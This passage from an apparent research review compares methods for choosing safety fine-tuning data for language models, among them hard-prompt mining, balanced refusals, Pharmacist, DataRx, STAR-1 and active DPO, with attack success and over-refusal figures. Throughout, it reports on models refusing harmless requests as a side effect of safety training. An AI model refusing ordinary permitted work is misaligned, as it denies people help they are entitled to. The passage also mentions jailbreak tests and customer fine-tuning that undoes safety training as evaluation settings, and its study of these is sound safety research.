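| Attack success, Random-Mixed minus Hard-Mixed | 8B | 2.8 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| Attack success, Random-Mixed minus Hard-Mixed | 3B | 3.4 | 2.0 to 4.8 |
| Refusal, Hard-Mixed minus Random-Mixed | 8B | 19.0 | 9.9 to 28.2 |
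| Refusal, Hard-Mixed minus Random-Mixed | 3B | 13.8 | 4.5 to 23.1 |

Chance in the selection of test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps between the mixed models. The gaps in attack success would still be detectable with only about 600 harmful prompts. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. This probably makes the intervals too wide, since prompts that succeed against one model tend to succeed against the other.

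These intervals don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. Fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in which prompts end up in the random half, and Gupta and colleagues report a single training seed (the number that fixes those random choices). Their control run gives some idea of how easily attack success changes. The 3B model's rate on WildJailbreak was 20.1% at the start, 11.8% after 1,244 plain harmless prompts and 15.7% after 2,488. The 3.9-point change between the last two checkpoints is larger than the 3.4-point difference between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed. The agreement between the two models is reassuring, but several seeds per training set would be much stronger evidence.

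### What the random arm leaves out

The random half came from the filtered pool, so the gain over uniform collection from the raw pool is unknown. It could be larger for attack success, because a random draw from the raw pool would include many prompts that never produced a harmful response (52% of the original prompts for the 8B model and 50% for the 3B model). But if easy prompts do teach finer distinctions, a raw draw might cause less over-refusal than either half of the filtered pool.

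The hard sets were also sorted from the highest harmful rate to the lowest, while the random sets were in random order. The training steps became smaller as each run went on, so the hardest prompts had the largest steps. Some of the gap between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed could come from this schedule rather than from the choice of prompts. Shuffling the hard half before training would remove the problem.

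Other evidence suggests that order can matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, moving from easy pairs to hard ones. Across three model families and three seeds, their method lowered attack success by an average of 16.5 points compared with training on the same data in random order. The method also changes the reference model, the fixed copy that keeps training from drifting too far, so order may not account for the whole gain. Still, the best results came from easy-to-hard training, the opposite of the order in the hard sets.

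Gupta and colleagues also chose the halfway comparison point after looking at the distribution of harmful rates, and they acknowledge this as a weakness. Some intermediate point is necessary, because by the end of the pool the hard and random runs have used the same prompts. Halfway is a reasonable choice, since 76% of the prompts in the easier half of the 8B pool had failed at most three times in 64. But Gupta and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 50 prompts, so they could have shown how the gap changed during training. A gap that held from a quarter of the pool to three quarters would be more convincing than a gap at one point.

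Finally, the three classifiers that chose the training prompts also judged the test responses. If they all make the same mistake, such as passing one kind of harmful answer as safe, training can reinforce it and the test won't reveal it. The test prompts also came largely from the same source as the training prompts, which favours a method that concentrates on the model's worst failures within that source.

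### Moderate difficulty in reinforcement learning

Experiments in reinforcement learning point towards prompts of middling difficulty. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They sampled several responses to each unsafe prompt and had another language model score them from 0 to 1 on points such as whether the reasoning recognised the risk and whether the answer was harmless. A prompt's difficulty *d* is one minus its average score. They discarded the easiest 10% and drew from the rest with a probability proportional to

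exp( −(d − d*)² / (2s²) )

Here *d\** is the average difficulty of the remaining prompts and *s* is their standard deviation. Under this rule, a prompt two standard deviations harder than average is about a seventh as likely to enter the training set as an average prompt, whereas Gupta and colleagues would have ranked the harder prompt near the top of their list.

Sun and colleagues compared this selection with random sampling. The reward rose and settled when they trained on the selected data, but never converged when they trained on the random data. This fits how the algorithm works, since a prompt contributes nothing to training when all its responses earn the same reward.

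The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because it shows only a training reward curve, with no attack success or over-refusal rates for the model trained on random data. Sun and colleagues also applied the same selection to the maths, coding and general reasoning problems mixed into training, so the safety prompts may not account for the difference. A model can also earn a higher training reward because its prompts are easier, unless both runs are scored on the same prompts.

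*SAVeR²* and the self-mined hardness experiment use different training methods and definitions of difficulty, so their results do not directly conflict. Both exclude some prompts at the extremes of difficulty. Together, they support at most the conclusion that prompts with mixed outcomes are more useful than prompts the model already handles. Their results differ on whether to favour the hardest of the remaining prompts.

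Mixing in harmless prompts appears to help in reinforcement learning too. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes training on harmful prompts, including attacks that target the model's weak points. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for being helpful, gave a better balance between safety and refusal than a safety reward on harmful prompts alone. Adding ambiguous prompts, which look toxic but are harmless, also reduced unnecessary refusals while maintaining safety.

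### Selection by coverage or quality

Other supervised experiments, in which researchers selected prompts by criteria other than difficulty, help to show whether the trade-off with over-refusal is specific to hard prompts. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons. The team found features that were active more often in safety data than in ordinary instructions, then repeatedly added the prompt that covered the most features missing from those already chosen.

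This first version favoured long prompts, which activate more features and are often jailbreaks. A second version divided the number of new features by the number of words. Li and colleagues used each version to choose 1,200 prompts and compared each set with 1,200 random prompts from the same dataset. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without earlier safety training. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on SALAD-Bench, a safety test with both jailbreaks and plain harmful questions.

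| Selection | Jailbreaks | Plain harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.7% | 3.5% |
| Most new features | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Most new features per word | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Fewest features | 21.8% | 2.3% |

The version that favoured long prompts beat the random draw on jailbreaks but lost to it on plain questions. Choosing prompts that resemble one kind of test can therefore lower performance on another, even when no difficulty score is used. The version that corrected for length beat the random draw on both. On plain questions, however, choosing prompts to cover as few features as possible did almost as well, so it is doubtful that coverage explains the improvement there.

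Li and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for these 1,200-prompt sets, but two of their other experiments allow a comparison. They trained the same model on 2,400 selected safety prompts and, separately, on 2,400 random prompts from the source dataset. The average unsafe rate across the safety tests was 2.1% with the selected prompts and 2.3% with the random ones. Average over-refusal was 56.5% with the selected prompts and 52.1% with the random ones. Selection again made the model slightly safer but increased over-refusal, though both differences are small enough that a second training run might reverse them.

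Changing the type of data had a much larger effect. Replacing half of the 2,400 selected prompts with harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals reduced over-refusal from 56.5% to 27.7%, but raised the unsafe rate from 2.1% to 4.4%. In the self-mined hardness experiment, adding harmless prompts to the hard half changed the 8B model's refusal rate by 35 points, compared with 19 points for switching between hard and random prompts.

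Examples can also be chosen for quality. *STAR-1* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained on 1,000 examples with middling scores from a language model had a safety rate 11.9% lower than those trained on 1,000 high-scoring examples. With 1,000 random examples from another dataset, SafeChain, the rate was 25.2% lower. The SafeChain examples also came from a different source and had responses written in a different way, so the larger gap cannot be attributed to choosing better prompts.

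## How many random safety examples does a selected one replace?

One selected safety example replaced about 1.2 to 1.6 random ones in the most detailed comparison, which Pham and colleagues ran at seven budgets on Llama 2 7B. Other teams report much larger savings, but the value of a selected example depends heavily on the random examples it is compared with. Some of these teams drew their random examples from a pool that contained bad ones, and others did not compare against a random draw from the same pool.

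### Balanced refusals against a random draw

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The resulting model gave unsafe responses to roughly 58% of the attack prompts in SALAD-Bench. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 50 to 1,000 safety examples mixed in, and changed only how they picked those examples.

They used a classifier to sort their raw pool into four types: refusals of harmful instructions, safe answers to harmful instructions, refusals of harmless instructions (such as declining to explain the robbery laws of Kentucky), and ordinary answers to harmless instructions. In a preliminary test, they added 50 random examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most, consistently over 10 draws.

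SSS-B, the steadiest of their methods, keeps only refusals of harmful instructions, then uses stratified sampling to draw equally from each category of harm. The table compares it with a random draw from the whole pool and gives confidence intervals. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Safety examples | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals | Random examples needed to match | Ratio |
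|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 46.9% ± 1.6 | 66 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 31.4% ± 4.1 | 132 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 20.4% ± 3.0 | 204 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 11.9% ± 1.5 | 315 | 1.3 |
| 350 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 9.8% ± 1.0 | 409 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 7.8% ± 0.9 | 788 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.3% ± 0.7 | over 1,000 | unknown |

The calculation draws a straight line between neighbouring random results. With 150 balanced refusals, attack success was 20.39%. Random draws gave 27.39% with 150 examples and 14.36% with 250, so the number of random examples that would give 20.39% is about

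150 + 100 × (27.39 − 20.39) / (27.39 − 14.36) = 204

Attack success falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the true curve probably lies below a straight line between the two points, and using the line slightly overstates the ratio. If the rate instead falls by a constant proportion between the points, the estimate is 196.

The ratios at small budgets are fairly reliable. If the intervals are 95% intervals, chance would not easily produce the gaps at 50, 100 and 150 examples. From 250 examples upwards the intervals overlap and no single gap is conclusive, although balanced refusals did better at every budget. The ratio of 1.6 at 500 examples is particularly uncertain because random draws improved so slowly by then that one point of attack success corresponds to hundreds of examples. The interval for balanced refusals at 500 is equivalent to anything from about 500 random examples to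 more than 1,000.

Results are similar on a second test, which uses BeaverTails prompts and the 0-to-4 harm score. On this test, 150 balanced refusals match about 205 random examples, and the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 1.4 for budgets up to 500. The advantage also carried over to four other models, two from the Llama 3 family plus Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The same calculation on their harm scores gives each a ratio of 1.3 to 1.4 at 50 examples.

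### Filtering or balancing?

Most of this gain seems to come from the filter. Pham and colleagues also tried balancing the categories without filtering out non-refusals, and each example selected that way replaced only 1.0 to 1.2 random ones. At 100 examples, balancing alone lowered attack success by 1.6 points, and adding the filter lowered it by another 5.6. At 150 examples, balancing lowered it by 4.0 points and the filter by another 3.0.

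Filtering the pool for refusals could produce the whole ratio by itself. If three quarters of the pool were refusals of harmful instructions and the rest taught the model nothing about safety, each refusal would be worth 1.33 random draws from the pool, whatever its category. Testing this would require an unbalanced random draw of refusals at every budget, which the main results don't include.

A supplementary experiment with BeaverTails comes close to answering this question. The team compared refusals written for the dataset's harmful prompts with randomly drawn question–answer pairs labeled safe in the dataset, and the refusals led to lower attack success at every size. But the two sets differ in both prompts and responses, so the refusals may not explain the whole difference.

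Choosing typical examples worked well only at small budgets. This method averages the embeddings in each category and takes the examples closest to the centre. With 100 examples, attack success was 28.6%, ten points below the random draw. With 500 it was 9.6%, and with 1,000 it was 8.7%, both worse than random. This is probably because examples near a centre resemble each other, so each one adds little after the first few. The method always picks the same examples and its results have no intervals, so a single unlucky run could also explain some of the pattern.

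These ratios are based only on harmful outputs. A set containing only refusals may also teach a model to refuse harmless requests after fewer examples than a random draw would, because the random draw includes some helpful answers to harmless instructions. A more complete ratio would compare how many selected and random examples are needed to reach both the same attack success rate and the same over-refusal rate.

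### The 41% reduction

Pham and colleagues claim in their abstract that 0.05% additional training data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%. The closest match in their results is a method that picks refusals by their similarity to labelled BeaverTails examples. With 100 examples, it gave a harm score of 1.39, which is 41% lower than the 2.37 for the model with no safety data. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000. An addition of 0.05% would be 10 examples, and the smallest set they tested had 50.

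The comparison with no safety data also overstates the benefit of selection. A random 100 examples gave a score of 1.84, so more than half of the 41% reduction would have come without selection. Compared with the random draw, selection reduced the score by 24.5%. The same method did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44) than with 100, which suggests that luck contributed to the best result.

### Examples that withstand a harmful update

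The methods so far choose examples without using the model that developers are training. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) does use it, but through its gradients instead of its responses. The method is designed for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The company first trains a model on safety examples. A customer then fine-tunes it on data that may include harmful answers, which can undo the safety training. Pharmacist aims to find the safety examples whose effect best survives the customer's fine-tuning.

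They write this as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over w: f( θ*(w) − α∇h(θ*(w)) )

where θ*(w) minimises Σᵢ γᵢ(w) gᵢ(θ)

Each candidate example *i* has an adjustable weight, and γᵢ turns the weights into shares that add up to 1. The second line trains the model on the weighted examples, where *gᵢ* is the loss on example *i*. The first line then moves the trained parameters a small step α that lowers the loss *h* on a set of harmful answers, making harmful answers more likely. The loss on safe answers to the same prompts is *f*. An example earns a high weight if training on it keeps the safe answers likely even after the harmful step.

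An exact solution would require retraining the model every time the example weights change. Liu and colleagues instead take a single training step from a model already given 200 steps of safety training, and treat the derivative that takes the most compute as a constant. With these shortcuts, an example's weight rises when its gradient points the same way as the gradient on the safe answers. This method is similar to the gradient scoring that Xia and colleagues used, except that the validation gradient comes from a model that has just taken a harmful step.

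In the main experiments, the team selected 5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails and trained a model on them. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful answers and the rest were maths problems. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 test prompts that the model answered unsafely.

| Model | Random 5,000 | Selected 5,000 | All 11,604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
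| Gemma 2 9B | 63.7% | 61.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.6% | 57.6% | 54.1% |

On Llama 2 7B, the team varied the share of harmful data in the second step from 0 to 30%. The selected examples beat the random ones at every level, by an average of 3.54 points, and did about as well as the full set (61.6% against 62.1% on average). On the other two models, training on the full set gave the lowest harmful score. Selection mainly shortened training there, but the selection run took longer than the training itself.

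Interpolating between the random 5,000 and the full set gives higher ratios than in the previous experiment. The 5,000 selected examples match about 8,500 random ones on Qwen2.5 and 10,400 on Gemma 2, so each selected example replaces about 1.7 random ones on Qwen2.5 and 2.1 on Gemma 2. On Llama 2, the selected examples did better than the full set, so the ratio is at least 2.3. These figures are very rough because the interpolation is linear across a gap of 6,600 examples.

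The differences are also uncertain. With 1,000 test prompts, the 3.8-point gap on Llama 2 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 8 points. Selection beat the random draw on all three models and on a second safety dataset, which supports a real effect, but the results depend oddly on the size of the harmful step. The harmful score was 61.3% with the step of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues chose, but 65.6% with 0.01 and 65.9% with 0.5, both slightly worse than random selection. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value should help. If they chose it using these same test scores, the published gap is probably too large.

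Switching datasets affected safety far more than selecting examples within a dataset did. Llama 2 trained on all of BeaverTails gave unsafe responses to 57.5% of test prompts even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. Trained on 2,500 random examples from RepNoise-Refusal, a dataset of refusals, it gave unsafe responses to 3.4%. The 200 safe answers that guide the selection also come from RepNoise-Refusal. The selector may therefore be doing what a simple filter for clear refusals would do, but the experiments don't compare the two.

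### Comparing the model's own answer with a safe one

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, select examples by how much safer the reference answer is than the answer the model already gives. They measure this inside the model. First, they run it on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers that comply, and average its internal activity for each group at every layer. For a prompt and answer *d*, the refusal score at layer *l* is

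s(d) = cos(h(d), R) − cos(h(d), C)

Here *h(d)* is the model's activity at that layer, *R* and *C* are its averages over refusals and compliant answers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Averaging *s* over the layers gives an answer's refusal score. The acquisition score is the reference answer's refusal score minus that of the model's own answer.

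When the team asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, the model's answer had a refusal score of −0.10 and the reference refusal had 0.14, so the example scored the difference, 0.24, and ranked near the top. When they asked how to rob the Louvre, the model already refused more firmly than the reference, so the example scored −0.02. In the toy pool, this method would rank F high, because F always draws a harmful answer and the dataset supplies a refusal to learn from. A would score close to zero. C could score high or close to zero, depending on which answer the model gave, since the method uses one answer per prompt.

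The team tested it on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on seven ordinary tasks, such as maths and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. "Balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' method.

| Safety pool | Model | No safety data | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
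|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama 3 | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| BeaverTails | Mistral | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Aegis | Llama 3 | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Aegis | Qwen2.5 | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Aegis | Mistral | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report the first row's drop from 59.2% to 13.7% in their abstract. The random draw in that row did much worse than adding no safety data, so no number of such examples could replace a selected one. The pool contains answers that are unsuitable for training. In one example, the supposedly safe answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food starts to give advice. The random baseline draws from the whole pool, while DataRx and balanced refusals first discard everything except refusals of harmful requests.

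Aegis, which seems to be a cleaner dataset, gives a better idea of what selection adds. The random sample already helped there, and DataRx lowered attack success by another 3 to 9 points. Even this gap includes the effect of discarding examples that aren't refusals. Picking the longest answers from Aegis raised attack success for Llama 3 to 53.7%. The pool therefore evidently contains bad examples, which are probably common among the longest answers.

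Another weakness is that the score measures the model's answers before fine-tuning on the new task, although its purpose is to prevent failures that this fine-tuning causes. A prompt would rank low if the model firmly refused it before fine-tuning, even if the model answered it dangerously after training on a thousand maths problems.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

The creators of *STAR-1* selected on quality and balance, without consulting the model they were about to train. They started with about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each prompt while following a written safety policy. GPT-4o then graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. To reach 1,000, the team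 repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

(share of examples from its source) × (share of examples in its harm category)

as long as both shares were at least average. This trims whatever is most common, so it balances the set in much the same way as stratified sampling.

The five trained models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and few other results extend well beyond 8 billion. The average safety rate rose on all five, by 54.5 points on the smallest model and 27.7 on the largest. But the comparisons with other training sets cover only the 1.5B and 7B models.

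The random 1,000 examples in the *STAR-1* comparison came from SafeChain, so the lack of selection alone can't explain their much lower safety rate. Training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of 1,000 raised the safety rate by only about four points, so a shortage of examples was not the problem. The comparison lacks a control that uses a random 1,000 from *STAR-1*'s own pool of 40,961, with responses written in the same way. About 58 of those would have had full marks.

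*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that the responses matter more than the choice of prompts. Its training set combines 900 harmful prompts drawn at random from SafeChain with 100 harmless ones, and uses rewritten reasoning. Each harmful example restates the problem, states in one sentence whether the request is harmful, and then stops. An 8B model trained on this set complied with 9.8% of harmful requests on average, compared with 17.5% after training on the selected examples of *STAR-1* and 72.2% after training on 1,000 ordinary SafeChain examples. Random prompts with well-designed responses thus did better than carefully selected prompts, but the paper describes the two methods as comparable under a different judge, so the safest reading is that selection gave no clear advantage.

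Other claims of large savings lack a random control. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, chosen by a score called Cliff-as-a-judge, made reasoning models about as safe as the full set did. A keyword filter needed 21,566 examples for similar results, and a filter based on a safety classifier needed 5,616. The full set is 57 times as large as the selected one, but the listed baselines don't include 700 random examples, so this ratio may overstate how many random examples each selected one replaces. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, 500 random examples came within two points of 1,000 random examples. If returns diminish as quickly here, 700 random examples might also come close to the full 40,000.

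### Does it help to consult the model?

Two of the methods in this section choose examples based on how the current model handles a prompt. DataRx scores the model's own answer, and Cliff-as-a-judge, from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looks for a sharp drop in the model's internal refusal signal as it reasons. Pharmacist uses the current model's gradients. DataRx and Pharmacist each score the pool once, before the main training run, so neither runs the full active learning loop. The methods from Pham and colleagues and from *STAR-1* would select the same examples for any model.

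The most direct comparison favours using the model to choose examples. DataRx had a lower attack success rate than balanced refusals in 37 of the 42 combinations of model, task and safety pool. On average, its rate was 9 to 14 points lower with BeaverTails and 1 to 3 points lower with Aegis. The 42 results are not independent, though, because there are only six rankings, one for each model and pool, and each is used for all seven tasks.

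DataRx's score favours references that refuse very clearly, which could also explain its better results, regardless of the model's weaknesses. This preference should help most in a messy pool. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting 100 examples using the reference answer alone and 100 using the gap between the reference and the model's own answer. Using the gap gave lower attack success in all six cases. With Aegis, for example, the rate was 0.7% instead of 3.4% on Llama 3, and 1.8% instead of 4.7% on Mistral.

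An earlier test by the same team removed differences between the reference answers by pairing every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. The team divided Aegis prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely. Training on the prompts it answered unsafely gave lower attack success on all three models. Gupta and colleagues also found an advantage for the hardest half of their pool when they mixed in harmless prompts. However, neither test trained on a random sample. A random sample would contain both kinds of prompt and presumably give a result in between, so the gain over uniform collection should be smaller than the gap between the two groups.

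Single runs make it hard to judge how much smaller. Zhang and colleagues report two figures for DataRx on Llama 3 with Aegis, 4.3% in the main comparison and 5.5% in a later one. Balanced refusals scored 6.0%, so the advantage of using the model to choose examples is either 1.7 points or about half a point. When the researchers varied the amount of safety data, lower attack success generally came with more refusals of harmless requests. The main comparison does not report over-refusal rates, so it is unclear whether DataRx's lead also came with more of these refusals.

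## Does active selection help when the model learns from preferences?

In the most direct test on harmlessness data, active selection had no consistent advantage over choosing response pairs at random. Experiments on summaries, questions and general instructions have reported gains, but they used different selection rules and did not measure harmful outputs.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or a judge labels the better response, and training makes the model favour it over the other. Developers can first use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and trains the language model on the pairs themselves by lowering this loss:

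L = −log σ(m)

m = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ]

*x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred response and *y⁻* the rejected one. π is the probability that the current model gives a response, and π_ref is the same probability under a copy frozen before training. The constant β controls how close the model stays to that copy, and σ(m) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). β log(π/π_ref) works as the model's own reward for a single response, so *m* is the margin between the rewards for *y⁺* and *y⁻*.

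Each pair updates the model with a strength proportional to σ(−*m*), where *m* is the margin by which the model favours the preferred response. At the start of training, *m* is 0 and σ(−*m*) is 0.5. It is 0.05 when *m* is 3 and 0.95 when *m* is −3, meaning the model favours the rejected response.

Developers can select prompts, pairs of responses, or both. In online training, the current model keeps generating new responses, so developers can run the full active learning loop and pay only for the labels they request. A fixed dataset is already labeled, so selection can only shorten training.

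### Entropy and margin against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, using Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The data included 10,000 harmlessness examples and 10,000 helpfulness examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Another 10,000 examples, covering general instructions, came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored the responses. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses before starting DPO.

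Their active method first ranks prompts by an estimate of entropy from *M* sampled responses:

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ|x)

The method ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's words, not of its outcomes. From the top prompts, it then takes the pairs with the largest margin between the model's own rewards. The random arm used the same number of labelled pairs.

For each run, they chose one judge to both label the pairs and compute the win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to the response from before DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The judges were DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and several versions of GPT-5. They also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to catch models that scored well with the judge but got worse at other tasks.

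The table gives the harmlessness results, averaged over three seeds. The win rates include standard deviations, and the accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Llama 3.2 3B | 86.3% ± 12.4 | 87.5% ± 6.7 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Beaver | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.2% ± 4.9 | 60.5% ± 6.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
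| Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% ± 38.7 | 96.5% ± 0.3 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% ± 1.3 | 96.7% ± 1.4 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% ± 32.3 | 97.4% ± 0.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% ± 2.8 | 72.7% ± 2.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
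| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6% ± 2.9 | 72.7% ± 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% ± 2.9 | 78.5% ± 5.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% ± 2.2 | 65.1% ± 3.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Active selection had the higher win rate in six of the 12 settings. Three of those leads were 1.2 points or less. The other three were around 20 points, and in each case random selection had lost more than nine points of benchmark accuracy, with a very large spread between seeds. One failed run out of three would produce about that pattern. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection led on every model, with a 19-point lead on Qwen3.

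Random selection also had the higher win rate in five of the six helpfulness settings and six of the nine settings with UltraFeedback prompts. On the largest model, Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-5 as the judge, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively selected pairs, so active selection left the model no better than before DPO. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

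Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still protect against failed runs. On harmlessness data, the average accuracy loss exceeded nine points in three settings with random pairs and in none with actively selected pairs. On UltraFeedback, it exceeded nine points in three settings with each method. This is weak evidence for a protective effect, and Oh and colleagues state in their abstract that active selection does not prevent such collapses significantly better than random selection.

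### Do strong pretrained models leave little to gain?

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern pretrained models. These models already have most of the relevant knowledge, and preference training mainly adjusts how they respond. Their own responses to any prompt are relevant and varied, so a random pair is already a useful example and careful selection adds little.

The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, which would require applying the same rule to models with weaker and stronger pretraining while keeping everything else fixed. The team acknowledges that it tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters. Stronger pretraining could shrink the benefit further at larger scales, but the team notes that much larger models might also behave in ways that are hard to predict.

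The selection rule may also be at fault. Suppose the model's margins are well calibrated, so that it is wrong about 5% of the pairs with a margin of 3. Training on such a pair pushes the model with strength 0.05 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, which averages about 0.09. A pair with no margin always pushes it with strength 0.5. Selecting large margins therefore favours pairs that have, on average, less than a fifth of the effect of a pair with no margin, unless the model is often confidently wrong.

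### Gradients as a measure of uncertainty

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the margin with a score based on gradients. For two responses, they compute the difference between the gradients of the model's own rewards:

g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

score = √( gᵀ V⁻¹ g )

The matrix *V* adds up *g gᵀ* over the pairs chosen so far, which lowers the score of any pair that resembles them. Suppose *V* starts as the identity matrix and the first chosen pair has g = (1, 0). A near-copy of that pair now scores 0.71, while a pair with g = (0, 1) still scores 1. Swapping the two responses in a pair doesn't change its score, so the method can rank pairs before anyone labels them.

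The theory behind the score bounds the error in the model's estimate of the reward difference. The proof covers simple fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one step remains unproven for transformers, the architecture language models use. They keep the gradients manageable by computing them only for LoRA's added parameters and compressing them much as Xia and colleagues did.

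The experiments tested the method with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. The baselines were random selection, an entropy-and-margin rule like the one Oh and colleagues tested, and a method that assumes rewards are a linear function of a response's features.

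A reward model labelled the pairs and scored the finished models on 100 prompts per task. *ActiveDPO* reports average reward in graphs, without a table of numbers. Its method generally had the highest reward across models and tasks, although in one comparison the other methods had caught up by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, which fits the explanation based on strong pretraining.

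The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues found that the entropy-and-margin rule did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama 2. They think the rule works early on, when many large margins are mistakes, and stops working once the model ranks those pairs correctly. Oh and colleagues did not test a gradient score, so their result does not rule out an advantage for one.

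The budgets also differ. With 50 labels per round, each choice matters a great deal. The training settings of Oh and colleagues imply about 10,000 labelled pairs per run, and by then, as in supervised fine-tuning, random examples may have reached diminishing returns.

### Near-ties or large gaps

Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for labelling near-ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. If a model estimates that one response is 1 to 5 points better than the other, the range is wide but the ranking is settled. If the estimated difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, the range is narrower but either response could be better, so a label is more useful. They aim for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they report needing fewer labels than existing methods on general preference data.

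Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that DPO works better on pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. They collected responses from 30 open models to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model, retrained after every batch of 64 prompts, predicted each response's quality, and each method used these predictions to choose two responses for a judge to compare. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting pairs. The table gives the judge's average quality scores, from 1 to 5, and the average gain on four benchmarks of maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference.

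| Selection of pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response | Benchmark gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Large predicted gap, by sampling | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 |
| Large predicted gap, by upper bound | 4.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 |

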